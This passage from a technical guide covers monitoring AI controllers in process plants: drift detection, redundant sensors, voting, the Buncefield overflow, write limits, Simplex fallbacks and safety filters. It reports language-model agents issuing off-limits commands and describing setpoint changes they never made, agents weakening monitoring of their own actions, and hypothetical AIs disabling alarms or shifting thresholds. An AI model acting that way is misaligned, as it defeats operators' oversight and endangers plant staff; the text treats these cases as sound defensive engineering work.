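Checking each input separately can miss a fault. With the clogged filter, a valve opening of 62.5% and a demand of 50 litres a second are both ordinary, but they don't normally occur together. If the AI forecasts the level or flow, software can also detect the mismatch by comparing each forecast with the actual value and applying the cumulative-sum test to the errors. A lasting error means that the process no longer matches the AI's model, even if the level controller is still compensating.

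Other warning signs in the outputs include larger or more frequent setpoint changes, a valve that spends more time fully open, and more frequent rejections by the validator. Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals per shift and the validator normally rejects 5% of them, an average of two. If rejections are independent, eight or more in one shift would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Although the validator has blocked all eight, the agent's judgement has probably worsened or the plant has changed.

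A third method is to compare the AI with a reference controller, such as the conventional level controller it replaced. The reference controller receives the same readings and calculates a valve opening, which the plant records but doesn't use. A growing gap between that opening and the AI's deserves attention.

This comparison has a technical trap. The reference controller's integral term keeps adding up any error, but its output never reaches the valve, so it can't correct that error. If the AI holds the level 2 centimetres below the setpoint, which may be perfectly acceptable, the reference controller's opening drifts upward by

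$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 3600 = 7.2 \text{ percentage points an hour}$$

with the integral gain of 0.1% per second for each metre of error used earlier. After half a day, the two controllers seem to disagree completely. To prevent this, software can reset the reference controller to the valve's actual position every few minutes and compare only the moves that each controller makes next.

Disagreement with the conventional controller doesn't by itself show that the AI is wrong. At Yokkaichi, operators questioned valve movements that turned out to be correct, and an AI adopted to improve on the old controller should differ from it. The monitor therefore needs a baseline for the usual gap, measured during a supervised trial, and should flag growth beyond it. The monitor also can't detect an error that both controllers share, such as a wrong level reading. Where no conventional controller could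 do the job, as with Yokkaichi's two valves, the previous version of the AI can serve as the reference.

A replay test helps distinguish a change in the AI from a change in the plant. Once a week, software gives the AI the same set of recorded situations, with its outputs disconnected from the plant. If the answers have changed, someone has retrained the controller, edited the prompt or replaced the language model. If they haven't, but the AI is behaving differently on the live plant, the plant has probably changed. A language model's answers can vary slightly from run to run, so its replay test has to allow for small differences.

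### When an approved change alters what is normal

Most detectors learn what normal operation looks like from past data, and an approved change to the control logic can make those data obsolete. Suppose the tank's level normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and engineers approve raising the setpoint from 2.0 to 2.2 metres. The level now sits ten standard deviations from its old average, and a detector trained on the old data will raise an alarm immediately and keep it on. A change to the gains can leave the average level and valve opening the same but alter how the two move together.

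Switching off the detector until things settle would stop the false alarms, but it would be off when a new fault is most likely. Retraining it on a mixture of old and new data can make it miss moderate faults, because a single model of normal operation has to cover every operating condition the plant has seen, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain in their work on graph networks. For example, a detector that accepts any level from 1.9 to 2.3 metres would no longer flag an unexplained rise from 2.0 to 2.2.

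*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman benchmark plant may not work in another. Researchers have proposed a separate model of normal behavior for each operating condition, with further models for the transitions between conditions. So far they have tested only parts of the idea, under fixed conditions.

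Retraining only on data from the new logic avoids the mixture but takes time. The graph network was trained on 400 simulated runs of 25 hours each, a total of 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months of continuous operation. Simpler detectors need much less data, but a plant that changes its logic every week may never collect enough. The new data can also contain the new fault, which the detector would then learn to treat as normal.

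Until there are enough trustworthy data, the simulation that reviewers saw before approval can serve as the reference. For the 2.2-metre setpoint, it predicted a lowest level of 1.3 metres during the morning peak. If the real level falls to 1.1 metres on the first morning, that shows, without months of data, that something differs from what the reviewers approved. Unlike comparing programs, this check can reveal a mistake that the reviewers approved, but only if the mistake makes the real plant behave differently from the simulated one.

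The plant can also use tighter limits for a while after each change. In the cumulative-sum test, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 during a one-week trial cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 16 minutes to 10. The lower threshold also causes about three false alarms a day for each quantity affected, which is reasonable for one tank on trial but not for the whole plant.

A head start speeds up detection of faults that appear as soon as the new logic starts, and it adds few false alarms. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) describes this option, in which the sums start above zero. According to SigmaXL, starting them at half the threshold of 5 cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while false alarms come every 430 samples instead of every 465. If nothing is wrong, the sums soon fall back to zero,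 so a head start does little to reveal a fault that develops later, such as a valve that begins to creep open.

### Monitoring the equipment instead of the controller

Some relationships in a plant don't depend on the control logic. In the tank, the inflow minus the outflow must equal the floor area multiplied by the rate at which the level changes. This holds for any setpoint and any gains, so a residual based on it remains valid after an approved change. So does one based on the relationship between a valve's position and the flow through it, unless the valve or pipe changes.

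Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, describes a way to learn such relationships from data. His model predicts the sensor readings $\hat Y$ as

$$\hat Y = b(h) + G\,U$$

where $b(h)$ is what a neural network expects from the plant's recent history $h$, $U$ contains the valve and pump commands that follow, and the matrix $G$ describes how those commands affect the readings. The method keeps the neural network fixed and repeatedly estimates $G$ from new data. If the effect of one valve has changed by more than normal variation can explain, that valve and the equipment connected to it become suspects.

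Niggemann tested the method on two Tennessee Eastman faults. In the first, a feed loses pressure and the controller compensates through a valve. In the second, the reactor's cooling valve sticks. By the end of the recordings, the method had identified the right valve in 248 of 249 evaluations for the first fault and in all 249 for the second. For the feed fault, the valve helps locate the problem but isn't the cause. The method raised a false alarm in 9 of 249 fault-free evaluations. The 249 evaluations come from 83 simulated runs, each tested with three versions of the model, so they are not fully independent.

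The method is slow because each estimate uses 19.2 hours of data, and Niggemann says the results don't establish how well it would work early in a fault. It could find the creeping drain valve weeks before the tank ran low, but it would be too slow to help with an inlet valve that sticks fully open. It also needs the valves to move enough, and independently enough, to show their separate effects. When they don't, it marks the result as undetermined, and this may happen often in a well-controlled plant in steady operation.

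## Independent and redundant sensors

A second sensor can expose a wrong reading, but only if the AI, the controller and the alarm don't all depend on the same instrument.

If the small water tank's alarm and trip share a level transmitter, one fault can disable both, as the earlier calculation showed. If the controller uses it too, the same fault can also start the overflow. For example, if the transmitter sticks slightly below the setpoint of 2.0 metres, the controller keeps opening the inlet valve. If this happens once in 50 years, the tank overflows just as often. A separate transmitter for the trip, out of action 1% of the time, would cut this to about once in 5,000 years, provided the rest of the safety system works.

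### Redundant, diverse and calculated measurements

Redundant sensors measure the same quantity in the same way. For example, two pressure transmitters at the bottom of a tank both infer the level from the weight of the liquid above them. If one breaks, the other still works, but a change in the liquid's density makes both readings wrong. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) traced many level transmitter failures on oil and gas installations to changes in density.

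Diverse sensors use different physical principles. A radar gauge on the tank roof measures the distance down to the surface, so the liquid's density hardly affects the reading, although foam might.

A calculated value needs no second level sensor. The balance of inflow and outflow described earlier (a mass balance) gives the expected change in level for a floor area $A$:

$$\Delta h = \frac{1}{A}\int (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,dt$$

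During the ten-minute morning peak, the level should fall by 90 centimetres. If an AI's edit makes the PLC calculate five sixths of the true level, the reading falls by only 75 centimetres. The 15-centimetre difference corresponds to a flow of 1 litre a second, so the flow meters have to be more accurate than that to reveal the error. The flow balance gives only changes in level, so if an edit subtracts 40 centimetres from every reading, the balance shows a sudden jump at the moment of the edit and nothing afterwards.

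The table shows which measurements would reveal four faults in AI-modified logic.

| Fault | Second sensor of the same kind | Diverse sensor | Mass balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter's signal wrongly scaled | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the level moves |
| Error in a code module that scales all level signals | Only if its signal bypasses the module | Only if its signal bypasses the module | Yes, when the level moves |
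| Drain valve creeps open | No | No | Yes |
| Inlet valve driven fully open | No | No | No |

Using physically different sensors doesn't help with the second fault, because a radar gauge and a pressure transmitter give equally wrong readings if they share the faulty code. With the last fault, every sensor reads correctly. The level is rising by 12.5 millimetres a second, the flow readings match, and more sensors would only confirm that the tank is filling. Stopping this fault requires a limit that acts on the reading, such as the trip at 2.8 metres.

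### Two-out-of-three voting

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Many safety systems therefore use three sensors and trip when at least two are past the limit. A single sensor stuck at a high or low reading then can't block a needed trip or cause a false one.

Engineers compare such arrangements by their average probability of failure on demand, the share of the time that the sensors would fail to respond if needed. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the standard approximations for dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of these failures and $\tau$ the time between tests.

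For one sensor, the chance of a failure between tests is about $\lambda\tau$. The failure occurs halfway through the interval on average, so it lasts for half of it:

$$P_1 \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Two-out-of-three voting fails when two sensors have failed. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that a particular pair has failed is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ over the interval. There are three possible pairs, so

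$$P_{2/3} \approx (\lambda\tau)^2$$

If a sensor has a failure rate of 0.02 a year and is tested yearly, the average probability that it won't work when needed is 0.01. With two-out-of-three voting among independent sensors of the same kind, that probability is 0.0004, one twenty-fifth as high.

These formulas assume that the sensors fail independently. The usual correction supposes that a fraction $\beta$ of failures has a common cause and disables all the sensors at once:

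$$P_{2/3} \approx \big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If $\beta$ is 10%, the first term is about 0.0003 and the second is 0.001, for a total of 0.0013. Common-cause failures now account for three quarters of the risk. The same correction gives these results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Trips when | Independent failures only | With 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
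| One sensor | It is past the limit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | Either is past the limit | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| Two out of two | Both are past the limit | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Two out of three | Any two are past the limit | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), a presentation from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, uses a slightly different formula for one-out-of-two voting but also gives 0.0011 with these inputs. When the calculation includes common-cause failures, a third sensor is useful mainly for preventing false trips.

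The logic and the shut-off valve can also fail, and their failure probabilities add to that of the sensors. If the valve fails on one demand in a hundred, replacing one sensor with three lowers the total probability of failure only from 0.02 to about 0.011.

Repairs can reduce protection more than hidden failures do. Keeping the plant running with all three sensors disconnected for a month whenever one needs repair adds almost 0.005 to the probability of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas also show that when a yearly test finds two sensors have failed independently, the voting has been out of action for four months on average. The average is six months for a common-cause failure.

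### What sensors have in common in practice

Hauge and colleagues, most of them from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a common-cause fraction of 15% for process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow. The 2013 handbook that the industry had been using gave 6%. In the example above, changing the fraction from 6% to 15% raises the probability of failure from just under 0.001 to 0.0018. The fraction varied a lot between installations, so 15% may not suit a particular plant.

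Several of the common-cause events had nothing to do with worn-out parts:

- Nine level transmitter failures came from choosing the wrong measuring principle for the application.
- Two level transmitters had wrong values in their data sheets.
- Five pressure transmitters gave wrong readings because of unclear measuring principles and incorrect calibration.
- Three pressure transmitters had their measuring range set the wrong way round.

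People made these mistakes, but an AI with write access to transmitter settings could also make the last three kinds, and could do so on many instruments within seconds. The data predate such systems, so the 15% doesn't include mistakes made by AI. Suppose an AI wrongly rescales all three of a tank's transmitters once in a hundred years, and nobody notices until the yearly test. This adds 0.005 to the probability of failure, almost four times the 0.0013 calculated earlier.

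### The Buncefield overflow

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The main official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which HSE and the Environment Agency published in 2011, after the criminal proceedings.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured its level and supplied three alarms, each set higher than the last. An independent switch above them should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

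| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | The tank starts to fill from a pipeline |
| 03:05, 11 December | The gauge sticks, below all three alarm levels |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, but none of the three could sound because they all used the stuck gauge. The tank filled for another two and a half hours before it overflowed, and petrol spilled for 24 minutes. (The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board had calculated in 2006 that the tank would have been full at about 05:20, which would make the spill 17 minutes longer.) More than 250,000 litres escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

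The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, which never properly identified the cause.

The switch failed for a different reason. It had a test lever, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever level after testing. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, so they didn't fit it. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and then leave it disabled. The formula for one sensor holds only if each test leaves the sensor working. If one test in a hundred leaves it disabled until the next test, the probability of failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.02.

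The gauge and the switch were separate instruments of different designs, so the tank nominally had diverse protection. But the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority found that problems with the gauge made the site rely more on the switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which made the site rely more on the gauge.

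At Buncefield, a tank level calculated from the inflow could have exposed the stuck gauge. The tank was receiving about 550 cubic metres of petrol, or 9% of its capacity, every hour. After 15 minutes with a flat reading, the gauge had missed almost 140 cubic metres, and the overflow was still more than two hours away. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data. But the supervisors had no display showing the flow in that pipeline, or even whether it was running.

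In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the Board called for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It wanted the protection to be automatic because a distracted operator could miss both the gauge and a final alarm. The Board also suggested connecting a small external tank to the main one by a pipe at the maximum safe level, with a sensor in the external tank to detect any liquid that spilled into it. The height of the pipe sets the trip level, so nobody can change it by accident. An AI couldn't change it through software either, though it might still be able to interfere with the sensor's signal.

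At Buncefield, anyone on the control room staff could change the gauge's alarm settings. This access apparently did not contribute to the accident, but an AI with the same access could have disabled all three alarms without altering the gauge itself.

### Using "alternative sensor output"

CISA and its partners recommend an "alternative sensor output", which has at least three reasonable uses. The second sensor's reading can go directly to the safety system, appear beside the first sensor's reading on the operator's screen, or go to software that blocks further AI changes when the two readings disagree.

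The last option needs a tolerance, a delay and a planned response. Suppose the tank's two transmitters are each accurate to within 2 centimetres, so their readings normally differ by at most 4 centimetres. The plant could block the AI's changes when the readings differ by more than 10 centimetres for 5 seconds. If the transmitter used for control sticks and the inlet valve opens fully, the difference passes 10 centimetres after 8 seconds and the block takes effect after 13 seconds, while the tank would take 80 seconds to overflow.

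Blocking new changes doesn't close the valve, so the plant also needs a rule for which reading to trust. Using the higher one protects against overflow, and using the lower one protects the outlet pump from running dry. The plant can apply both rules at once, but this causes some unnecessary trips.

The AI must not be able to edit the second transmitter's scaling, the tolerance or the comparison. CISA and its partners separately advise sending data out of the control network without giving AI systems lasting access back into it. An outside monitor with a one-way copy of the second reading could check the level but not alter the transmitter. But if the AI also uses that reading for control, a fault in the second transmitter can both cause a dangerous rise in level and hide it.

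### When the AI manages the sensors

An AI can make sensors less independent without touching the instruments. The evidence for this is indirect, because people made the mistakes at Buncefield and those recorded in Hauge and colleagues' data. But an AI could plausibly be given the job of choosing between sensors, smoothing their readings or recalibrating them.

Choosing between sensors is risky if the AI judges them by its own expectations. Suppose transmitter A reads 2.0 metres and transmitter B correctly reads 2.4. An AI that learned what is normal from A's readings may discard B as faulty. If the AI discards one of three sensors and the logic still requires two to be past the limit, the voting becomes two-out-of-two, which is worse than a single sensor. The probability of failure rises from 0.0013 to 0.019. The logic should therefore count a rejected sensor as a vote to trip, or switch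 to one-out-of-two voting until someone has repaired the sensor.

Smoothing makes a noisy reading steadier but also delays it. A common filter moves the displayed value $y$ towards the measurement $x$ at a rate set by a time constant $T$:

$$T\,\frac{dy}{dt} = x - y$$

When the measurement rises steadily, the filtered value ends up about $T$ seconds behind. Suppose an AI applies a 20-second filter to every level signal, including those used for the trip. If the inlet valve then opens fully, the high alarm sounds after 59 seconds instead of 40. The tank overflows at 80 seconds, and the trip comes at 84 seconds instead of 64. The filtered readings agree with each other throughout, so detecting the lag by comparing readings would require an unfiltered signal.

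Recalibration can do the most lasting damage. If A reads 40 centimetres too low and the AI adjusts B to match, both are wrong and comparing them can no longer reveal the error. The plant can avoid this by calibrating each sensor against a physical reference, such as the gauge on the tank wall, and never against another sensor. It can also recalibrate the sensors on different days, with someone checking the first before anyone adjusts the second.

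## Fixed safety limits and the fallback they trigger

More sensors can show that a tank is filling too fast, but stopping it requires a limit that triggers a response. Training an AI to avoid high levels doesn't create such a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a controller will respect process limits while it learns or afterwards. Plants usually need those limits to hold at every step, so something outside the AI has to enforce them.

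### Four limits on one tank

Fixed safety limits range in severity from blocking a single command to stopping the process. The examples here use the larger tank, which has a floor area of 10 square metres, normally holds 2.0 metres of water and overflows at 3.5 metres. In them, an AI controls the outlet valve, which releases 0.02 cubic metres a minute for each per cent it is open. At the normal inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the valve stays 50% open.

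| Limit | Setting for the tank | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Write bound | Valve opening between 30% and 80% | Software refuses the AI's command |
| Rate limit | At most 5 percentage points a minute | Software slows the change down |
| Handover threshold | Level of 2.5 m | A conventional controller takes over the valve |
| Safety trip | Level of 3.0 m | The safety instrumented system closes the inlet valve |

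The write bound leaves more time to respond before the tank overflows. If the AI could shut the valve completely, the tank would overflow in 15 minutes. With the bound, the AI can only close the valve to 30% open, which still lets out 0.6 cubic metres a minute. The level then rises by 4 centimetres a minute, and the tank overflows in 37.5 minutes. But if the inflow dropped to 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the bound would prevent the AI from closing the valve far enough to stop the tank from slowly emptying.

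The rate limit adds only two minutes to this, because the valve still reaches 30% after four minutes. It helps more with brief errors. If a bad reading lasts five seconds, the valve moves less than half a percentage point before the reading recovers.

### Write limits on a live plant

Researchers in South Korea have tried such limits on a real plant. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change setpoints on a test plant that produces very dry air for industrial use. Every command went through one piece of software, which asked the same questions in the same order:

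1. Is this setpoint on the list that the agent may change?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed something on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the largest permitted step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

If the command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back from the plant. It logged every command, including those it refused.

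In 14 runs, the software refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. These figures probably overstate how often the agents would overreach in normal use, because Joo and Kim told them the goal but not which setpoint they could change or how far. Eleven of the 15 commands for an off-limits setpoint were for the chilled-water temperature, which should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature, according to the plant's notes. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

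A limit on step size alone would probably not have stopped the nine cumulative violations. Nobody changed a setting by hand during the runs, so the check for recent human changes remains untested.

The agents' accounts were much less reliable than the software's log. In at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it issued no commands, and for four of them it gave values supposedly read back from the plant. Operators should therefore use the plant's own records to determine its state, including whether the fallback is in control.

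### Where to put a limit

A limit has to act early enough for the response to finish before the hazard. The latest safe place for it is

$$x_{\text{limit}} = x_{\text{haz}} - r_{\max}\,t_{\text{response}}$$

where $x_{\text{haz}}$ is the value at which the hazard occurs, $r_{\max}$ is the fastest rate of change and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the total time from reaching the limit until the process stops getting worse. If the tank's level can rise by 0.1 metres a minute and the safety system needs one minute, the latest trip is at $3.5 - 0.1 = 3.4$ metres. At double the inflow, it is at 3.3 metres. The tank's actual trip at 3.0 metres is early enough for any rise up to 0.5 metres a minute, which would take an inflow of 5 cubic metres a minute with the outlet shut.

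The rate should be the fastest the equipment can produce, including anything the AI could make it do. The plant's records show only the fastest rate so far. One way to be sure of the figure is to fit the inlet pipe with a plate that has a small hole in it, which restricts the flow whatever the software commands. For a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter, the rate has to be the highest reached between the limit and the hazard.

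Measurement errors also reduce the margin. Dearden subtracts a delay from the time available to account for the tolerance of the trip setting. If the tank's level transmitter reads 5 centimetres low, the trip comes half a minute late at the normal inflow, so the latest setting falls from 3.4 to 3.35 metres. Where deposits or corrosion could slow the equipment and there is no better information, Dearden suggests assuming that response time grows by 10% of its original value each year. After ten years, the safety system would need two minutes instead of one. At double the normal inflow, the latest trip would then be at 3.1 metres, or 3.05 with the transmitter error, which is close to the actual setting.

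The same formula works for the handover threshold, with the trip level in place of the overflow level. Suppose software checks the level every 30 seconds and the conventional controller needs a minute to open the outlet valve. The response then takes up to 90 seconds, so to avoid a trip the handover must happen by 2.85 metres, or by 2.7 metres at double the inflow. The threshold of 2.5 metres is low enough for both cases.

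### A simple controller in reserve

The usual design for the handover is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the plant and a simple, well-understood one takes over when necessary. Its early developers wanted to make it safer to change industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused to install a proven process improvement because the last edit to the PLC code had stopped production. With Simplex, the plant could try the new code and fall back on the old if problems arose.

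The switching condition depends on the recoverable region $R$, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant within its limits. Let $x$ be the current state and $F(x,u)$ the set of all states the plant could reach before the next check if it carries out command $u$. The command that goes to the equipment is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{AI}} & \text{if } F(x,u_{\text{AI}}) \subseteq R \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

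In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha writes that the system rejects a command that might lead to instability and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt". The condition therefore doesn't require anyone to judge whether the AI's command is good.

For the tank at normal inflow, the recoverable region extends to 2.9 metres, because the level can rise by another 10 centimetres while the outlet valve opens. At double the inflow, it extends to 2.8 metres, and the fully open valve can only just match the inflow. If the inflow is any higher, the region is empty because the simple controller can't prevent a trip from any level, and the plant has to cut the inflow instead. The switching software therefore needs the inflow as well as the level, along with the valve's capacity and speed, but no information about how the AI works.

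Finding the recoverable region of a large plant is much harder. If engineers underestimate the region as a precaution, the simple controller takes over more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer reduce this problem for mobile robots by calculating a region that fits the current conditions (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The simple controller may also be difficult to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the controller is safe (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021).

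The best-known use of the idea is in aviation. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

There is less evidence from process plants. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied Simplex to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a more recent design that accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets stability and safety conditions, and otherwise uses a conventional controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also builds on Simplex, partly because realistic learned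 systems cannot yet be completely verified.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version, which plans $N$ steps ahead and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{AI}} - u_0\|^2$$

subject to three conditions. The planned states must follow the plant model $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, every state and command must stay within its limits, and the last state must lie in a region from which the plant can remain safe. The filter sends $u_0$ to the equipment and repeats the calculation at the next step. It needs a model of how each command affects the plant, while Simplex can manage with a cautious estimate of how far the plant could move before the next check.

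Suppose a filter must keep the tank level at or below 2.5 metres and predicts the level one minute ahead. The level is 2.48 metres, and the AI requests a valve opening of 30%, which would raise it to 2.52 metres. The filter increases the opening to 40%, the smallest correction that keeps the level within the limit, and the level rises to 2.50 metres. A minute later the filter increases the opening to 50%, which holds the level at 2.50 metres for as long as the AI keeps requesting 30%.

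The filter's corrections prevent an overflow but hide the fault, because the high alarm at 2.6 metres never sounds. The tank has also lost half a metre of spare capacity. A plant that uses a filter should therefore count the filter's corrections and hand control to the conventional controller if they persist.

Safety filters can also make equipment chatter, or move back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists this as a drawback, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that systems intervening only at the last moment can cause oscillation at the edge of the safe region. This would add wear to a real valve.

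Yin and colleagues tested filters in simulation, including on four connected water tanks. With a crude on/off pump command and no filter, the system broke its limits in 93.63% of time steps. A conventional filter and two filters trained by reinforcement learning each reduced this to zero.

The conventional filter did worse when its model was less accurate. In one test, a simulated cart had to follow a moving target while balancing a pole. The cart was nonlinear, but the filter used a simplified linear model. Violations occurred in 23.31% of time steps without the filter and 68.08% with it. Under stronger noise, the filter found no solution. Yin and colleagues attribute these results to the filter looking only a few steps ahead, though the inaccurate model may have contributed. Plant operators need to decide in advance what happens when the filter finds no solution.

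The best of the learned filters had no violations in any test and doesn't need a plant model to run. But checking mathematically whether it is always safe does require one, so operators who want a guarantee still face the problem of modelling their plant.

### A fallback that drifted with the plant

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows that a safety limit can work while the fallback it triggers fails. A language model chose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each target took effect, a validator simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the results against nine limits. If the results broke any limit, the column kept the last target that had passed.

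At one operating point, after a 20% increase in feed, the agent abandoned the required purity in 6 of 10 runs without the validator and proposed whatever the drifting column was producing as the new target. The validator accepted the early targets because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it rejected one, the last accepted target had already drifted from the required purity. In one run, the agent then tried to return to the required purity, but the validator rejected the move as physically impossible and kept the drifted target.

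The limits still prevented most of the harm. In the worst runs, the total deviation from the required purity fell from about 11.5 to 0.77, in Rosenthal's units. But the column didn't recover within the hour. Returning gradually to a fixed target approved by engineers would probably have been a better fallback than using the AI's last accepted target. Rewording the agent's instructions removed the fault in all 10 runs.

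Rosenthal's results also suggest that returning to conventional control often sacrifices little performance. When a disturbance hit the column during normal operation, the agent's errors without the validator were about ten times as large as those of a standard model-based controller. The agent did better when the column had to reach its target from unusual starting conditions, with errors about a third as large. These figures come from one simulated column and mainly from one language model.

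### Keeping the limits out of the AI's reach

A safety limit doesn't protect against an AI that can change it, even if the AI isn't malicious. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own actions. In a plant, an AI asked to reduce unnecessary handovers could raise the threshold for them so high that they happen too late to avoid a trip.

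Where the limit must be placed depends on what the AI can change. A supervisory agent can write setpoints but not code, so it cannot change a limit inside the PLC program. An AI that loads programs could delete that limit in an ordinary edit, so its limits belong in a separate device, such as a gateway that handles all its commands, and the trip belongs in the safety instrumented system.

It must also be impossible to bypass the device. In the Simplex design of Sha and colleagues, new control software can communicate with the rest of the plant only through the safety unit. Joo and Kim's agents had only one path for writing, but people could change setpoints through other software, and an earlier incident at the plant involved a series of changes from outside the agent's server. If an AI gained access to one of those other routes, the limits would not apply.

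Software can interfere with a safety limit without editing it if both run on the same computer. For example, a complex controller stuck in a long calculation could use so much processor time that the simple controller acts too late. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety unit higher priority, and Sha suggests putting the simple controller on a dedicated chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

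An AI can also make a limit wrong without changing it, for example by doubling the flow, so the plant has to protect every quantity in the limit formula. For the tank, this means fixing a maximum inflow as well as the trip level, so that the AI can't change either.

### When the fallback fails

CISA and its partners warn that adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail. They advise operators to cover these failures in their safety and incident procedures, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the AI, since it may go unused for months and then have to work immediately.

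The first difficulty is transferring control to the conventional controller without making the valve jump. Software usually does this by setting the controller's integral term so that its first output equals the current valve position. Sha and colleagues describe a similar procedure for replacing software, in which the new program runs on live readings but takes control only after it has settled. If the switch fails, the old program resumes automatically.

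However, a smooth transfer can be the wrong choice in an emergency, because it starts from the valve position the faulty AI set. Suppose the AI has bypassed its write bound and shut the tank's outlet valve, and the conventional controller takes over at 2.5 metres with the same gains as in the small tank. If the controller starts smoothly from 0%, it opens the valve so gradually that the level peaks at 2.84 metres about seven minutes later. If it starts from its own calculated output, it immediately commands a 75% opening, and the level begins to fall once the valve has moved far enough. Had the write bound worked, the valve would have been at 30%, and the level would have peaked at 2.59 metres even with the smooth start. A plant can use the smooth start for planned transfers and the direct start when the AI has failed.

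The old logic may also no longer suit the plant. If an AI has doubled the flow through the tank, the old controller's usual valve opening of 50% lets out only half of what comes in. Opening the valve fully can stop the level rising but can't lower it. The procedure for reversing the change therefore has to reduce the inflow before restoring the old logic. Similarly, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical fault can change how a system behaves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

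A process takes time to recover after a setting is restored. After every run, Joo and Kim's software returned the setpoint to its original value and confirmed the reset. But the test chamber's temperature responds with a time constant of about three hours, so more than a third of any temperature change would remain three hours later.

Some fallbacks, such as the one at Yokkaichi, rely on manual control. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills this requires. Regular practice with the fallback would maintain those skills and reveal hidden faults in the equipment. If a fallback develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and the plant tests it yearly, it is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

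Shutdown is the last resort, and it can itself be dangerous. When the safety system closes the tank's inlet valve, water backs up in the vessel upstream. If that vessel has a floor area of 5 square metres and one metre of free space, it overflows five minutes later unless something stops its inflow. A reactor may still need cooling and stirring after its feed stops, and a slurry may solidify in the pipes if the heating is shut off too. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each part of the plant and the order in which to reach those states.

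### False trips and missed ones

An earlier limit catches more faults but also interrupts normal operation more often. Suppose a false trip costs \$50,000 in lost production and an overflow costs \$20 million. It would then be worth accepting up to 400 false trips to prevent one overflow. But restarting a plant is also risky. If one restart in 1,000 causes an accident that costs \$20 million, each false trip costs \$70,000 on average, and the break-even point falls to about 286 false trips.

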